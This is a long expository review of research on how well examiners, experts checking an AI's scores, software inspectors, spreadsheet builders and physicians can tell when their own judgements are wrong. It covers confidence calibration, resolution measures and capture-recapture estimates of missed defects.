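Gill and Bramley found a statistically significant relationship between confidence and accuracy for every kind of judgement, yet they also remark that the examiners didn't seem to have much awareness of their own skill at judging. The results for Physics grades show why both statements are fair. Examiners who were "very confident" were right more than twice as often as usual, but they felt that sure about only about 54 of 900 grades. For the other 94%, there was little, if any, difference in accuracy between "fairly confident" and "not confident" judgements, so the area under the ROC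 curve is barely above chance.

The examiners' confidence ratings would have been modestly useful for deciding which pairs to recheck. Rechecking every Physics pair on which the examiner was less than "very confident" would have covered 61% of the pairs and found 79% of the wrong choices.

These figures pool examiners who may have used the scale differently. One Physics examiner gave the original grade to only 6% of scripts, yet was more confident on average than a colleague who did so for 28%. Physics examiners often gave lower grades than the scripts originally received. An examiner whose standard is too strict will misgrade many scripts without finding any of them difficult, so their confidence can't be expected to reveal those errors.

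It is also debatable how wrong these examiners were. Award meetings set grade boundaries using statistics as well as judgement. Gill and Bramley also didn't tell the examiners that all the scripts had earned an A, B or C, so examiners who assumed that some must be worth a D or an E would have graded too low. In History, where marking is less reliable, some of the original marks may have put the two scripts in the wrong order.

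In both subjects, the Principal Examiner for the paper was the most accurate examiner at both tasks. The Physics Principal Examiner's confidence was also a useful guide to accuracy, at least at the top of the scale. When "very confident", this examiner got 82% of grades and 95% of comparisons right, against 35% and 69% when "fairly confident", though these figures come from only one person.

### Experts checking an AI's assessments

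A more recent experiment tested for missed errors more directly, because the researchers planted some. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) built an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience watched 12 videos and scored each on ten qualities. For each quality, they then saw the AI's score and reasons, rated their agreement on a scale of 1 to 5, and could change their own score.

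Dong and colleagues had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, at least two points away from the originals. After screening, 26 of these planted errors remained, 9 too generous and 17 too harsh. In the instructions, they warned the experts that the AI could be wrong but didn't mention that any scores had been changed. For comparison, they used 80 unaltered scores that were within a point of the score they considered correct.

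An agreement rating combines a verdict on the AI's score with how strongly the expert holds it, so it isn't quite a confidence report, but it can also rank the AI's scores from most to least doubtful. Planted errors usually got lower ratings than good scores (area under the curve 0.77). But if a rating of 1 or 2 counts as catching an error, the experts caught only 44% of the planted errors and also rejected 10% of the good scores.

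Both figures can be true because the area depends only on the order of the ratings, while the catch rate depends on the cut-off. If an expert gives a planted error a 3 and a good score a 4, the correct order raises the area, but a cut-off of 2 still misses the error. This must have happened often, because the average agreement rating was 2.73 for planted errors, which is above the cut-off, and 3.85 for good scores.

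A standard model from signal detection theory treats the two sets of ratings as overlapping bell curves of equal width. With an area of 0.77 and a false-alarm rate of 10%, it predicts that experts catch 41% of errors, close to the 44% observed. In this model, moving the cut-off far enough to catch 80% of errors would also reject about 42% of the good scores.

The published figures also imply that the area for the passes alone, meaning the scores that experts rated 3 or higher, was between 0.65 and 0.74. That is far better than in the visual-search experiment, where students' confidence barely distinguished a miss from a correct "absent". But the experts had a big advantage because they had already scored every video themselves and could compare the AI's score with their own. Some experts may also have used 3, the middle of the scale, to mean "not sure" when a yes-or-no question would have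 forced them to decide.

Comparing the AI's scores with their own works for experts only if their own scores are accurate. The experts' first scores were off by 0.87 points on average, and the experts agreed only moderately with one another, so it makes sense that they missed many of the planted errors. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off, 41% of those that were three points off and 55% of those that were four points off, the largest error possible on this scale.

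Dong and colleagues also report that experts rarely changed their own scores, doing so 17% of the time when the AI's score was good and 21% when it was planted. They suggest that experts often recognise a bad score without acting on it, but an expert who thinks the AI is wrong has no reason to change their own score. A better measure of harm is how often a planted score led an expert away from the right answer, which Dong and colleagues put at 17% of the revised ratings.

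One researcher decided the right answers after reading the experts' scores and discussion and the AI's comments. That could have favoured the AI, but the area stayed at 0.77 or 0.78 when Dong and colleagues used four other standards based only on the experts' first scores. The screening of planted errors probably matters more. They dropped errors that a viewer could recognise only with outside knowledge of the subject, so the 44% applies to errors that an attentive viewer could have confirmed from the video.

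One error that nobody had planted shows a gap in the screening. A video on meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, put DNA copying in the wrong phase. The AI noticed the error, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, although one commented that they didn't know enough biology to judge.

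## Software inspectors estimating how many defects they missed

Most graders in the studies so far did not have to estimate how many errors they had missed. Software companies have a practical reason to ask for that estimate. In a software inspection, engineers read a program or a specification closely, looking for errors, which they call defects. Somebody then has to decide whether to pass the document or have it inspected again, and that depends on how many defects are left. A literature review found that inspections of code and design documents catch only 57% of the defects on average.

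The simplest way to estimate how many defects remain is to ask the inspectors what share they think they found. Another method compares the lists of defects from several inspectors, without using their own estimates.

### Thirty engineers at Bosch Telecom

El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich (1999), in *The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections*, tested the simple approach on three groups of ten professional developers at Bosch Telecom in Germany. Each developer worked alone, inspecting a module written in C from the company's running systems. They used a one-page checklist of 27 questions, such as whether every loop ends correctly.

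Each group inspected a different module of 375 to 666 lines. The three modules contained 10, 8 and 11 known defects. An experienced developer, in some cases the module's author, had planted most of them by putting back defects the company had once found and fixed. When a participant reported a genuine defect that was not on the list, the researchers added it and rechecked everyone's reports. After the inspection, each participant estimated the percentage of defects they had found.

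An inspector who finds 15 defects and believes this is 75% of them is implying that the module had 15/0.75 = 20, so 5 are left. El Emam and colleagues compared this implied total with the true one. Suppose an inspector finds *F* defects, which is really a share *s* of them, and claims to have found a share *c*. The true total is *F*/*s* and the implied total is *F*/*c*, so

relative error = (*F*/*c* − *F*/*s*) / (*F*/*s*) = *s*/*c* − 1

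A negative value means the inspector was overconfident and overestimated the share of defects they had found, while a positive value means they underestimated it.

The median relative error in the engineers' estimates was zero, and the middle half of the errors ranged from −25% to +21%. One engineer, who normally worked on a different platform, gave a very low estimate and had a large positive error. As a group, the engineers were neither overconfident nor underconfident. But with 30 people, the true median could be about 15 points higher or lower, so mild overconfidence is still possible.

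The known defects may not have included every defect. Participants found some that nobody had planted, and there may have been others that nobody found. If a module with 10 known defects really had 12, an engineer who found 6 and claimed to have found 60% would look perfectly accurate but would have found only half, a relative error of −17%.

### How an unbiased group can contain badly wrong individuals

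A median of zero means that the people who claimed too much balanced those who claimed too little. It says nothing about how far off they were. For a module with ten defects, the quartiles at Bosch correspond roughly to the top and bottom rows here:

| Defects found | Share claimed | Implied total | Relative error | Implied number left | Really left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 80% | 7.5 | −25% | 1.5 | 4 |
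| 6 of 10 | 60% | 10 | 0% | 4 | 4 |
| 6 of 10 | 50% | 12 | +20% | 6 | 4 |

A quarter of the engineers were at least as overconfident as the one in the top row. That engineer's estimate of the total is off by 25%, but the estimate of the number left is off by 62%. The relative error in the total is smaller because the six defects already found count toward both the estimated and the actual total, as El Emam and colleagues point out in an appendix. The relative error in the number left equals the relative error in the total divided by 1 − *s*, the share of defects that the inspector missed.

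The results also don't show whether engineers who claimed to have found more defects had actually found more. If all 30 had written "60%" without thinking, and the middle half of them had really found between 45% and 73% of the defects, the median and quartiles would have been the same. Such a group would have no overconfidence on average and no resolution. The engineers' answers did vary, but the relative errors don't show how well those answers distinguished good searches from bad ones.

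The engineers may not have adjusted their estimates much to the module they inspected. The typical engineer guessed too high a total for the module with 8 defects, about the right total for the one with 10, and too low a total for the one with 11. This pattern would fit engineers assuming that any module of this kind has about ten defects. But only ten engineers inspected each module, and the differences between modules were not statistically significant, so the pattern may be due to chance.

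A 1985 doctoral thesis by Richard Selby provides better evidence on resolution, and El Emam and colleagues give it as their reason for trying the method. Selby compared people who looked for faults by reading code with people who ran tests, and asked them all to estimate what percentage of the faults they had found. The correlation between the estimated and actual percentages was 0.57 overall and 0.79 for the code readers. Code readers may have a better idea of which parts they failed to follow than testers, who mostly see whether the output looks right, but this is a guess.

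Unlike a median, a correlation doesn't show whether estimates are too high or too low overall. If everyone in Selby's study had given an estimate 20 points higher, the correlation would be the same. Together, the two studies suggest that software engineers reading code can make estimates that are about right on average and can tell a thorough search from a poor one, but neither study shows both for the same people.

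The Bosch engineers rated their experience with C and with the type of software on six-point scales, and neither rating correlated significantly with the relative error of their estimates. Overconfident veterans would have produced a negative correlation, but with 30 people, the study could easily have missed a true correlation of −0.3. The test also can't show whether experienced engineers made smaller mistakes, because relative error is signed. If experience reduced overestimates and underestimates alike, the correlation would stay at zero.

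### Estimates against never inspecting again

Companies that reinspect documents at all have often relied on rules of thumb. One is to compare the number of defects found with the usual number, and take a high count as a sign of a bad document and a low count as a sign of a bad inspection. This fails when a bad document gets a bad inspection, because the two can cancel out and give a normal count.

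El Emam and colleagues consider two better rules. A company can set a limit on the density of the defects that remain. If the limit is 10 per thousand lines, five defects left in 600 lines (about 8 per thousand) would pass, but five left in 50 lines (100 per thousand) would not. Or the company can require the inspection to find at least a certain share of the defects. Both rules require an estimate of the total number of defects, which the company can calculate from the share the inspector claims to have found.

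At Bosch, as in many companies, engineers almost never reinspected anything. The researchers therefore asked how much more often the estimates would lead to the right decision than a policy of always passing the document. They tried a wide range of thresholds, and also supposed that teammates had found none, a quarter, half or three-quarters of the defects that the engineer had missed. Their measure was

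relative accuracy = (*A* − *A*₀)/*A*₀

where *A* is the share of right decisions using the estimates and *A*₀ is the share using "always pass". When the standard was lax, the two did about equally well, because passing was nearly always right. When it was strict, the estimates did far better. They hardly ever did worse, and El Emam and colleagues conclude that companies could use them whatever threshold they choose.

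This comparison is easier to win than it sounds. If a standard is so strict that only 1 of the 30 inspections meets it, always passing is right once and always reinspecting is right 29 times. Always reinspecting therefore has a relative accuracy of 28, even though it ignores the engineers.

Estimates could produce this whole pattern even if they carried no information about individuals. For an engineer working alone, the rule about the share found passes the module if the claimed share is above the threshold. Suppose again that everyone claims 60%, and that this is the true median. At any threshold below 60%, every module passes, as under the default policy. At any threshold above 60%, every module is reinspected, which is right at least half the time and more often as the threshold rises. So a constant answer would never do worse than always passing and would do much better at strict thresholds.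 To show that the estimates pick out the right modules, one would have to compare them with the better of "always pass" and "always reinspect" at each threshold.

The estimates in the experiment also had no consequences. In a company, a high estimate of an inspection's effectiveness lets a late project skip another round of inspection, and El Emam and colleagues acknowledge that this could tempt people to exaggerate. They suggest holding estimators accountable for the quality of the documents they pass, since a study of cost estimates found that accountability was associated with better accuracy.

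### Counting the missed defects from two lists

The rival method, capture-recapture, needs no self-report from inspectors. In 1976, the mathematician George Pólya posed the problem of estimating missed errors for two proofreaders who read the same text separately. Biologists already used the same reasoning to estimate animal populations. They caught and marked some animals, released them, and counted how many in a second catch carried a mark, which gave the method its name.

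Suppose one inspector finds 10 defects and another finds 8, and 4 are on both lists.

| | Second inspector found it | Second inspector missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First inspector found it | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| First inspector missed it | 4 | unknown | |
| Total | 8 | | |

The second inspector found 4 of the 10 defects that the first had found, which suggests a detection rate of 40%. If the second inspector's 8 defects are 40% of the total, the total is 20. In general, with *n*₁ and *n*₂ defects on the two lists and *m* on both, the estimate is

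*N* = *n*₁*n*₂/*m*

If one inspector finds 10 defects, another finds 8, and 4 of these are the same, the estimated total is 10 × 8/4 = 20. Together the inspectors found 10 + 8 − 4 = 14, so an estimated 6 remain. The defects each inspector found serve as seeded errors for measuring the other, so neither needs any insight into their own work.

The method's weak point is its assumption that the second inspector is as likely to find defects the first one missed as defects the first one found. Some defects are hard for everybody. Suppose a document has 20 defects, and two inspectors each have a 90% chance of finding any of the 10 easy ones and a 10% chance of finding any of the 10 hard ones. On average, each finds 9 easy ones and 1 hard one, and their lists share 8.1 easy ones and 0.1 hard ones. The estimated total is 10 × 10/8.2, or about 12. Together the inspectors have found 11.8 different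 defects, so they seem to have found nearly everything, but they have missed 8.2.

The size of the bias depends on how much the defects differ. If the chance of finding a defect is the same for both inspectors but varies between defects, with mean *p* and variance *v*, the estimate comes out near

*N* / (1 + *v*/*p*²)

In the example, *p* is 0.5 and *v* is 0.16, which gives 20/1.64, again about 12. The estimate is also too low when inspectors talk to each other, because their findings overlap too much. Specialising in different kinds of defect leaves too little overlap, which raises the estimate.

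Real inspections show the same problem. Padberg's *Empirical Interval Estimates for the Defect Content After an Inspection* describes six software professionals who reviewed the specification of a cash machine. Individually they found 9, 7, 6, 13, 9 and 6 defects, and together they found 23 of the 30. The standard estimate for reviewers of unequal skill, which assumes that all defects are equally easy to find, gives a total of about 25 from these counts. A manager relying on it would have expected about 2 remaining defects when there were 7.

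Statisticians have developed versions that allow for hard defects. The best known, the jackknife, is based on how many defects only one inspector found, because a large number suggests that others were missed. In its simplest form, the estimate is *D* + *f*(*k* − 1)/*k*, where *k* is the number of inspectors, *D* is the number of defects they found together, and *f* is the number that only one of them found. In the example with easy and hard defects, two inspectors would get 13.6 from this formula. Six inspectors would find 14.7 defects on average and estimate 17.6, much closer to the true total of 20. But no formula based on the inspectors' lists can count defects that no inspector would ever recognise, whereas an inspector's own estimate could include a general allowance for them.

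### How well the two methods have done since

The first team to use capture-recapture on inspections, at Bell Labs in the early 1990s, had no documents with a known number of defects, so it asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. The inspectors said they did, but this was weak evidence because their intuition was also untested.

Later researchers used documents whose defects they knew. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) applied the main versions of capture-recapture to requirements documents that software professionals had inspected at a NASA centre. The estimates tended to be too low, and no version was accurate enough to use with fewer than four inspectors. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues,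 2000) came to the same conclusion and recommended the jackknife. So did most of the evaluations covered by *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004), which added that the field still needed experience of using the method in practice.

The need for four inspectors is a serious limitation because many companies use fewer. It also means that the two-list version, the easiest to explain, is the least trustworthy.

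Padberg is harsher, and considers both capture-recapture and a related curve-fitting method too unreliable for practical use. Their estimates vary widely, and a manager can't tell which are badly off. Padberg's alternative compares an inspection with earlier ones whose defect counts later became known, and attaches a level of confidence to each estimate. For eight of 16 inspections, its estimates were off by only 6.6% on average. Padberg discarded the estimates for the other eight because the confidence was so low. Discarding low-confidence estimates is sensible, but eight inspections are too few to show that the method would work elsewhere, especially since Padberg divided the set only after seeing that the method did poorly on the full set.

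El Emam and colleagues did not compare the engineers' estimates with capture-recapture. Biffl, Halling and Köszegi (2003), in *Investigating the accuracy of defect estimation models for individuals and teams*, made such a comparison in a university experiment where 177 inspectors in 30 teams examined a requirements document. When they combined the individual estimates within each team, the results were more accurate and less scattered than the individual estimates, and also outperformed one of the best methods based on inspection data.

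If the Bosch result is typical, averaging several engineers' estimates should help, because individual estimates are unreliable but show no bias as a group. If six engineers with errors like those at Bosch erred independently, the middle half of the team averages would lie within about 9% of the truth, compared with about 23% for individual estimates. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that the whole team shares. If all six know nothing about a certain kind of defect, all six will overestimate the share of defects they found.

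Biffl and colleagues also found that the technique people used to read the document considerably affected how accurate their estimates were. This matters for the Bosch study because everyone in it had a checklist. Someone who has worked through its 27 questions knows which ones they skipped or couldn't answer, so they may have a better basis for an estimate than someone who only read the code from top to bottom.

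### Spreadsheet inspectors and spreadsheet builders

Raymond Panko, who has studied spreadsheet errors since the 1990s, takes a much gloomier view of people's confidence. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 1999), 60 students inspected a spreadsheet containing eight seeded errors, first alone and then in groups of three. Alone, they found 63% of the errors and were overconfident about how well they had done. The groups found 83%.

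The group figure also shows that inspectors tend to miss the same errors. If three people each missed 37% of the errors independently, all three would miss only 5% (0.37³). The groups missed more than three times that share. Students found no new errors while working together, and one group lost an error that a member had found earlier. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007) describes an experiment on program code in which individuals found 23% of the seeded errors and groups of three found 44%, compared with the 54% expected if they had missed errors independently. In both cases, some errors were hard for nearly everyone to find, which causes capture-recapture to underestimate the total.

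In an experiment in Panko (2008), *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, students built a two-year income forecast from a written description and then estimated the probability that they had made an error in their own work. The 35 who worked alone put it at 18% on average, and 86% of them had made an error. Another 45 students worked in groups of three. They put the probability at 13%, and 27% of the groups had made an error. The groups were only slightly more confident than the students working alone, and their estimates were closer to the truth mainly because far fewer of their spreadsheets had errors.

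After showing one class how few of their spreadsheets were correct, Panko asked the students who had worked alone to raise their hands if they thought theirs was one of the correct ones. Well over half did.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Hitting the Wall*, Panko (1996) had 72 students prepare a spreadsheet bid for building a wall. Of these, 27 made errors. The most common error was forgetting that each crew had two people. Nineteen of the students who had made errors later checked their own spreadsheets, after 20 minutes of instruction in how to find errors. Only 3 corrected everything, and 12 changed nothing.

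The students' confidence did not differ significantly between spreadsheets with errors and spreadsheets without. A test of this size would have missed a moderate difference (an area under the curve of about 0.64) about half the time, so confidence may have carried some information, but it clearly wasn't a reliable way to pick out the faulty spreadsheets.

### Why the engineers looked so much better than the students

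A large part of the contrast comes from the question. The Bosch engineers estimated a share of the defects, while the spreadsheet builders estimated the chance that there was any error at all, and a small mistake about one's accuracy has a huge effect on that chance. If each cell has a probability *e* of being wrong, independently of the others, a spreadsheet with *n* cells has an error with probability

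1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

*Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) reports that the students who built the income forecast alone got 4.6% of the cells wrong. At that rate, 86% of spreadsheets with about 42 cells would contain an error. The students' own estimate was 18%, which would be right if they got only about 0.5% of the cells wrong. The 68-point gap between what they believed and what happened therefore corresponds to believing that 99.5% of cells are right when 95.4% are. That is still a bad misjudgement, since they made about ten times as many errors as they allowed for, but they might have looked only slightly overconfident if Panko had asked what percentage of their cells were correct.

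The wording of the question may also affect the answer. "What percentage of the defects did you find?" implies that there were defects and can prompt people to think about the ones they missed. Someone who has just finished a spreadsheet can answer "Did you make an error?" from a general feeling that it went well. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, mentions developers who couldn't see how their spreadsheets could contain an error after spending so much time testing them.

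The question can't fully explain the difference. Panko's lone inspectors were overconfident, even though their task of finding errors in a spreadsheet they hadn't built was close to the Bosch engineers' task. Hargis and colleagues' student proofreaders were also overconfident, even though they estimated a share just as the engineers did. On the Bosch measure, the proofreaders' average results correspond to a relative error of −20%. Given the uncertainty in the Bosch median, the difference is real but not enormous.

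Panko attributes differences of this kind to feedback. In the research on experts he reviews, bridge players have well-calibrated confidence, and they see how every hand turns out and analyse it afterwards. Blackjack dealers watch just as many hands but don't need to think about them, and they are no better calibrated than lay people. Software developers regularly learn from testers and customers what they missed, whereas people who make spreadsheets seldom find out because they seldom test them. The Bosch engineers had never done a formal inspection or estimated a number of defects, but they had years of experience with bugs that turned up after someone thought the code was finished.

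A lack of feedback would also explain why experience alone helps so little. In the spreadsheet experiments that Panko reviews, experienced users worked faster than inexperienced ones but found no more errors. If nobody tells them what they overlooked, they will think they have done a better inspection when they find the usual number of errors in less time.

The most direct test of this explanation is only mildly encouraging. Before students built a spreadsheet, Panko told them what percentage of earlier students had got the same task wrong. In *Are We Overconfident in Our Understanding of Overconfidence?*, Panko reports that this lowered their confidence but reduced their error rate only minimally. A doctoral student, Justin Goo, tried feedback again and found somewhat less overconfidence but no significant reduction in errors. Neither experiment gave people years of seeing their own mistakes,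 as the bridge players have had. A general warning can only lower everyone's confidence, without helping a builder tell whether a particular spreadsheet is wrong.

Appearance can make it harder to estimate how many errors were missed. In another experiment that Panko describes, people rated their confidence in four spreadsheets that varied in size (small or large) and formatting (plain or attractive). They had modest confidence in three and much more in the large, attractive one, although a large spreadsheet has more places for an error. The students in Glenberg and colleagues' research made a similar mistake with longer texts.

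Nobody can measure how overconfident spreadsheet inspectors are outside the laboratory, because nobody knows how many errors they miss there. Panko lists intensive inspections of 85 working spreadsheets, most of them by commercial auditors, which found errors in 94% of the spreadsheets. None of these inspections had several inspectors search separately and report their own lists, so there are no separate lists to compare for an estimate of how many errors remained.

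## Physicians' confidence in their own diagnoses

Physicians who feel sure of a diagnosis are judging their own work, like the people who built Panko's spreadsheets. But they also have to act as graders when they decide whether to accept the diagnosis or to order another test, look something up or call a colleague. Hospitals could leave that decision to physicians if physicians reliably felt less sure when they were wrong.

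### Students, residents and faculty on hard cases

In 2005, Charles Friedman and colleagues compared confidence with correctness on 36 difficult cases. The participants were senior medical students, third-year residents (doctors training in a specialty) and faculty internists at least two years out of training. They read long case summaries, which often left out the biopsy or scan that would have led straight to the answer. After naming a diagnosis, they said on a four-point scale whether they would ask for further help, and the researchers treated not wanting help as a sign of confidence. The researchers called confidence and correctness "aligned" when a participant was confident and right, or doubtful and wrong.

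As Today's Hospitalist's *You think the diagnosis is correct, but are you right* (2005) reports, the participants got only 40% of the diagnoses right. Residents got 44% and faculty 50%, which puts the students at about 26% if the groups were of equal size. Confidence was aligned with correctness in 78% of the students' cases, 63% of the residents' and 64% of the faculty's. When residents' confidence was out of line, they were overconfident 41% of the time and underconfident 59% of the time. For faculty, the split was about 35% to 65%. For every 100 cases, these percentages imply:

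| | Residents | Faculty |
|---|---|---|
| Right and confident | 22 | 27 |
| Right but doubtful | 22 | 23 |
| Wrong and doubtful | 41 | 37 |
| Wrong but confident | 15 | 13 |

The faculty made fewer mistakes than the residents but were hardly better at telling which of their diagnoses were wrong. The area under the curve is about 0.64 for faculty and 0.62 for residents. Experience had not made the faculty overconfident as a group, since they were confident in about 40% of their diagnoses and right in 50%.

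The students' confidence was aligned with their correctness in 78% of cases. Friedman's explanation is that the cases were far too hard for them and they knew it. Someone who doubted every diagnosis would have been aligned in 74% of the students' cases, 56% of the residents' and 50% of the faculty's. The students beat that by about 4 points, the residents by 7 and the faculty by 14. Alignment is therefore a poor way to compare people who differ in how often they are right.

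The standard is also harsh. A doctor who is 60% sure of every diagnosis, and right 60% of the time, is perfectly calibrated. But if 60% counts as "confident", this doctor will be out of alignment in 40% of cases. Wanting help also isn't quite the same as lacking confidence. A careful doctor who thinks a diagnosis is 70% likely to be right may still want to check it, and Friedman's team would have counted that as underconfidence whenever the diagnosis was right.

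### Four cases, two of them very hard

Meyer and colleagues (2013) gave 118 general internists in the United States four written cases, two easier and two harder. Each case unfolded in stages, from the patient's history through the physical examination to test results. At each stage, the doctors listed up to three possible diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10.

The doctors got 55.3% of the easier cases right and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. If those ratings are read as percentages, the doctors were overconfident by about 17 points on the easier cases and 58 on the harder ones. These figures are rough, because a rating of 6.4 doesn't have to mean 64%. Still, the doctors would have to be using the scale very oddly for a drop of 0.8 to represent a drop of 50 points in accuracy.

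Doctors who were more confident asked for fewer additional diagnostic tests. On the harder cases, doctors asked for more reference materials but, as Scientific American's *Finding the Right Confidence Interval* notes, not for more second opinions or referrals.

### The hard-easy effect

Psychologists already knew this pattern from general-knowledge quizzes. *Probabilistic Mental Models* (Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting, 1991) distinguishes the overconfidence effect from the hard-easy effect, in which overconfidence grows with the difficulty of the questions. Researchers can produce both effects in people whose judgement is sound, although the usual interpretation is that people fail to notice when a question is hard.

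The choice of cases can make a well-calibrated doctor look miscalibrated. Suppose that 100 patients come in with the same symptoms, and that 90 have a common disease while 10 have a rare one that looks just like it at first. A doctor who diagnoses the common disease every time, with 90% confidence, is perfectly calibrated. If a researcher writes "easy" vignettes about patients with the common disease, the doctor gets them all right and looks underconfident by 10 points. On "hard" vignettes about patients with the rare disease, the same doctor is always wrong and looks overconfident by 90 points.

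Noise in the ratings has a similar effect, through regression to the mean. Suppose half of a doctor's diagnoses have a 90% chance of being right and half have a 50% chance. The doctor can tell which is which, but in one case out of four gives the wrong rating through carelessness or a passing mood. Average confidence on the hard cases is then

0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 90% = 60%

which is 10 points too high. On the easy cases, it is 80%, which is 10 points too low. Over all the cases together, average confidence and average accuracy are both 70%, so the doctor has no general tendency to be overconfident.

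Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argue that psychologists had paid too little attention to regression and to two related problems. Confidence scales have ends, so when accuracy is close to the bottom of the scale, mistaken ratings can hardly be anything but too high. There is also a problem in the arithmetic. Overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, so accuracy appears on both sides of the comparison when researchers ask how overconfidence varies with accuracy:

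Cov(accuracy, overconfidence) = Cov(accuracy, confidence) − Var(accuracy)

Overconfidence falls as accuracy rises, a pattern called the hard-easy effect, unless confidence rises by at least a full point for every point of accuracy. Hardly anyone's confidence rises that much. Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, worked out the exact conditions and concluded that all types of judges show the effect in almost all realistic situations, so finding it in doctors is very little evidence of anything particular to them.

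### What survives the objection

According to Harvey (1997), some overconfidence remains in general-knowledge studies even when researchers choose representative questions. Harvey also thinks that people who attribute overconfidence to regression mean something different by the word than others do.

Noise can't be the main reason Meyer's doctors were overconfident, because noise alone would have made them underconfident on the easier cases. Their confidence was too high on both the easier and the harder cases, averaging 6.8 out of 10 while they were right about 31% of the time. The choice of cases is a much better explanation. Half were conditions that 94% of internists fail to diagnose, and no internist sees that mix in practice, so the experiment doesn't measure how overconfident doctors are with their ordinary patients.

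However, the objection doesn't make the doctors' confidence a more useful warning. The doctor in the example above is perfectly calibrated but still sends ten patients home with the wrong diagnosis, and is exactly as sure about them as about the other ninety. Identifying those ten from the doctor's confidence would require resolution, meaning lower confidence in wrong diagnoses than in right ones. Average overconfidence on a set of hard cases doesn't measure that.

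Few medical researchers have measured resolution. In *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, Aiyer, Higham and Yeung reviewed 77 studies in which clinicians reported their confidence in a diagnosis. Only 33 analysed how well confidence matched accuracy, and 11 compared confidence in right and wrong diagnoses. The reviewers found little evidence that clinicians were well calibrated at any level of experience. Clinicians were overconfident in some studies and underconfident in others. The reviewers didn't grade the studies for quality. More than half of the 77 used written cases, so much of this evidence is open to the same objection about how researchers choose cases.

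### Headaches that may be urgent

Lakhlifi, Kouzy and colleagues (2025), in *Physicians' metacognition in medical decision-making*, designed an experiment to address some of these criticisms. They wrote 60 short cases of patients with acute headaches. Half contained at least one warning sign, such as fever or a stiff neck, that makes a headache urgent under official guidelines. Fifty-two general practitioners, emergency physicians and neurologists in France decided whether each patient needed investigation within 24 hours. The doctors marked their confidence on a line that ran from "I make my decision randomly", which the researchers recorded as 50%, to complete certainty.

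The doctors were right 78.6% of the time and their confidence averaged 87.5%, so they were overconfident by 8.9 points. All but six were overconfident. Their overconfidence was far smaller than in Meyer's experiment, and the mix of cases may explain a good part of it. The doctors recognised 72% of the urgent cases and 85% of the others. If they behaved the same way in a clinic where only one headache in ten was urgent, they would be right about 84% of the time, and their overconfidence would shrink to about 3 points.

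The doctors' confidence partly tracked which decisions were wrong. The typical doctor was 4 points more confident when right than when wrong. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ was 0.6, so the confidence ratings left out about 40% of the evidence behind the decisions. Lakhlifi and colleagues call this relatively good insight, but wonder whether such small differences would change what a doctor does.

For patients, the dangerous error is to call an urgent headache non-urgent. This is also the decision most like a grader's pass, because the doctor has looked for warning signs and found none that seem to matter. The published averages show that confidence was a weaker guide here:

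| Doctor's decision | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 89.0% | 81.7% | 7.3 points |
| Not urgent | 87.7% | 84.2% | 3.5 points |

Lakhlifi and colleagues found that confidence was significantly higher for patients who really were urgent than for those who weren't. This is a rearrangement of the comparison between 7.3 and 3.5, so the difference between those numbers is probably not due to chance. That difference fits the laboratory finding that people's confidence is less informative when they report that something is absent. The doctors also missed many more cases with a single warning sign than with two or more, but their average confidence was about the same for both.

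The paper also reports that the more accurate doctors were less overconfident, with a correlation of −0.69. But overconfidence here is confidence minus accuracy, and confidence was practically unrelated to accuracy across doctors. With the spread of scores in the paper, the subtraction alone would produce a correlation of about −0.70. Another reported result, that doctors typically underestimated their overall score by 10 points when asked at the end, can't be right as published. At least three-quarters of the doctors estimated 83.3% or higher, and about three-quarters scored 83.3% or lower, so the typical doctor can't have underestimated.

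*Knowledge, Confidence and Preparedness for Brain Death Determination*, a survey of anaesthesiology residents, found better resolution, although it tested their knowledge of the rules for determining brain death and not their diagnoses. The residents were right on 90.8% of the answers they marked as confident and 63.3% of the rest. Rechecking only the unmarked answers, 36% of the total, would have found about 69% of the wrong ones. The survey describes the residents as underconfident by 16.7 points, since they marked only 64% of their answers as confident and got 81% right. That comparison doesn't mean much, because a resident who marks an answer as confident only when at least 85% sure, say, should leave many right answers unmarked.

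### Experience

In the headache study, seniority made no detectable difference to overconfidence or resolution, but a sample of 52 doctors across three specialties could only have revealed large differences.

*Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology* (Helm, Baroz and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that training improves resolution. Medical students, dermatology residents and board-certified dermatologists chose one of three diagnoses for each of 50 photographs of skin conditions and rated their confidence from 33%, the chance of guessing right, to 100%. The researchers measured resolution with a correlation called gamma, which uses every pair of a right and a wrong answer from the same person that differ in confidence. Gamma is the share of these pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, minus the share in which the wrong one does.

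| | Overconfidence | Gamma | Pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists | 6.3 points | 0.35 | 67.5% |
| Residents | 5.5 points | 0.23 | 61.5% |
| Medical students | 14.8 points | 0.07 | 53.5% |

The students' confidence was barely better than chance at separating their right answers from their wrong ones. The differences between dermatologists and residents, both on this measure and in accuracy, were not statistically significant. So some training clearly helps, but the benefit of further years of practice is less certain. Similarly, experience in maths made examination markers more confident but hardly more accurate.

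The students in Helm's study were the most overconfident group, whereas Friedman's students seemed to know their limits. The question format may explain the difference. A student who has to name a disease without suggestions can easily notice that nothing comes to mind, but one of three listed names will usually look plausible. Helm's students had also never been formally taught dermatology, so they may not have known enough to see how similar the options were.

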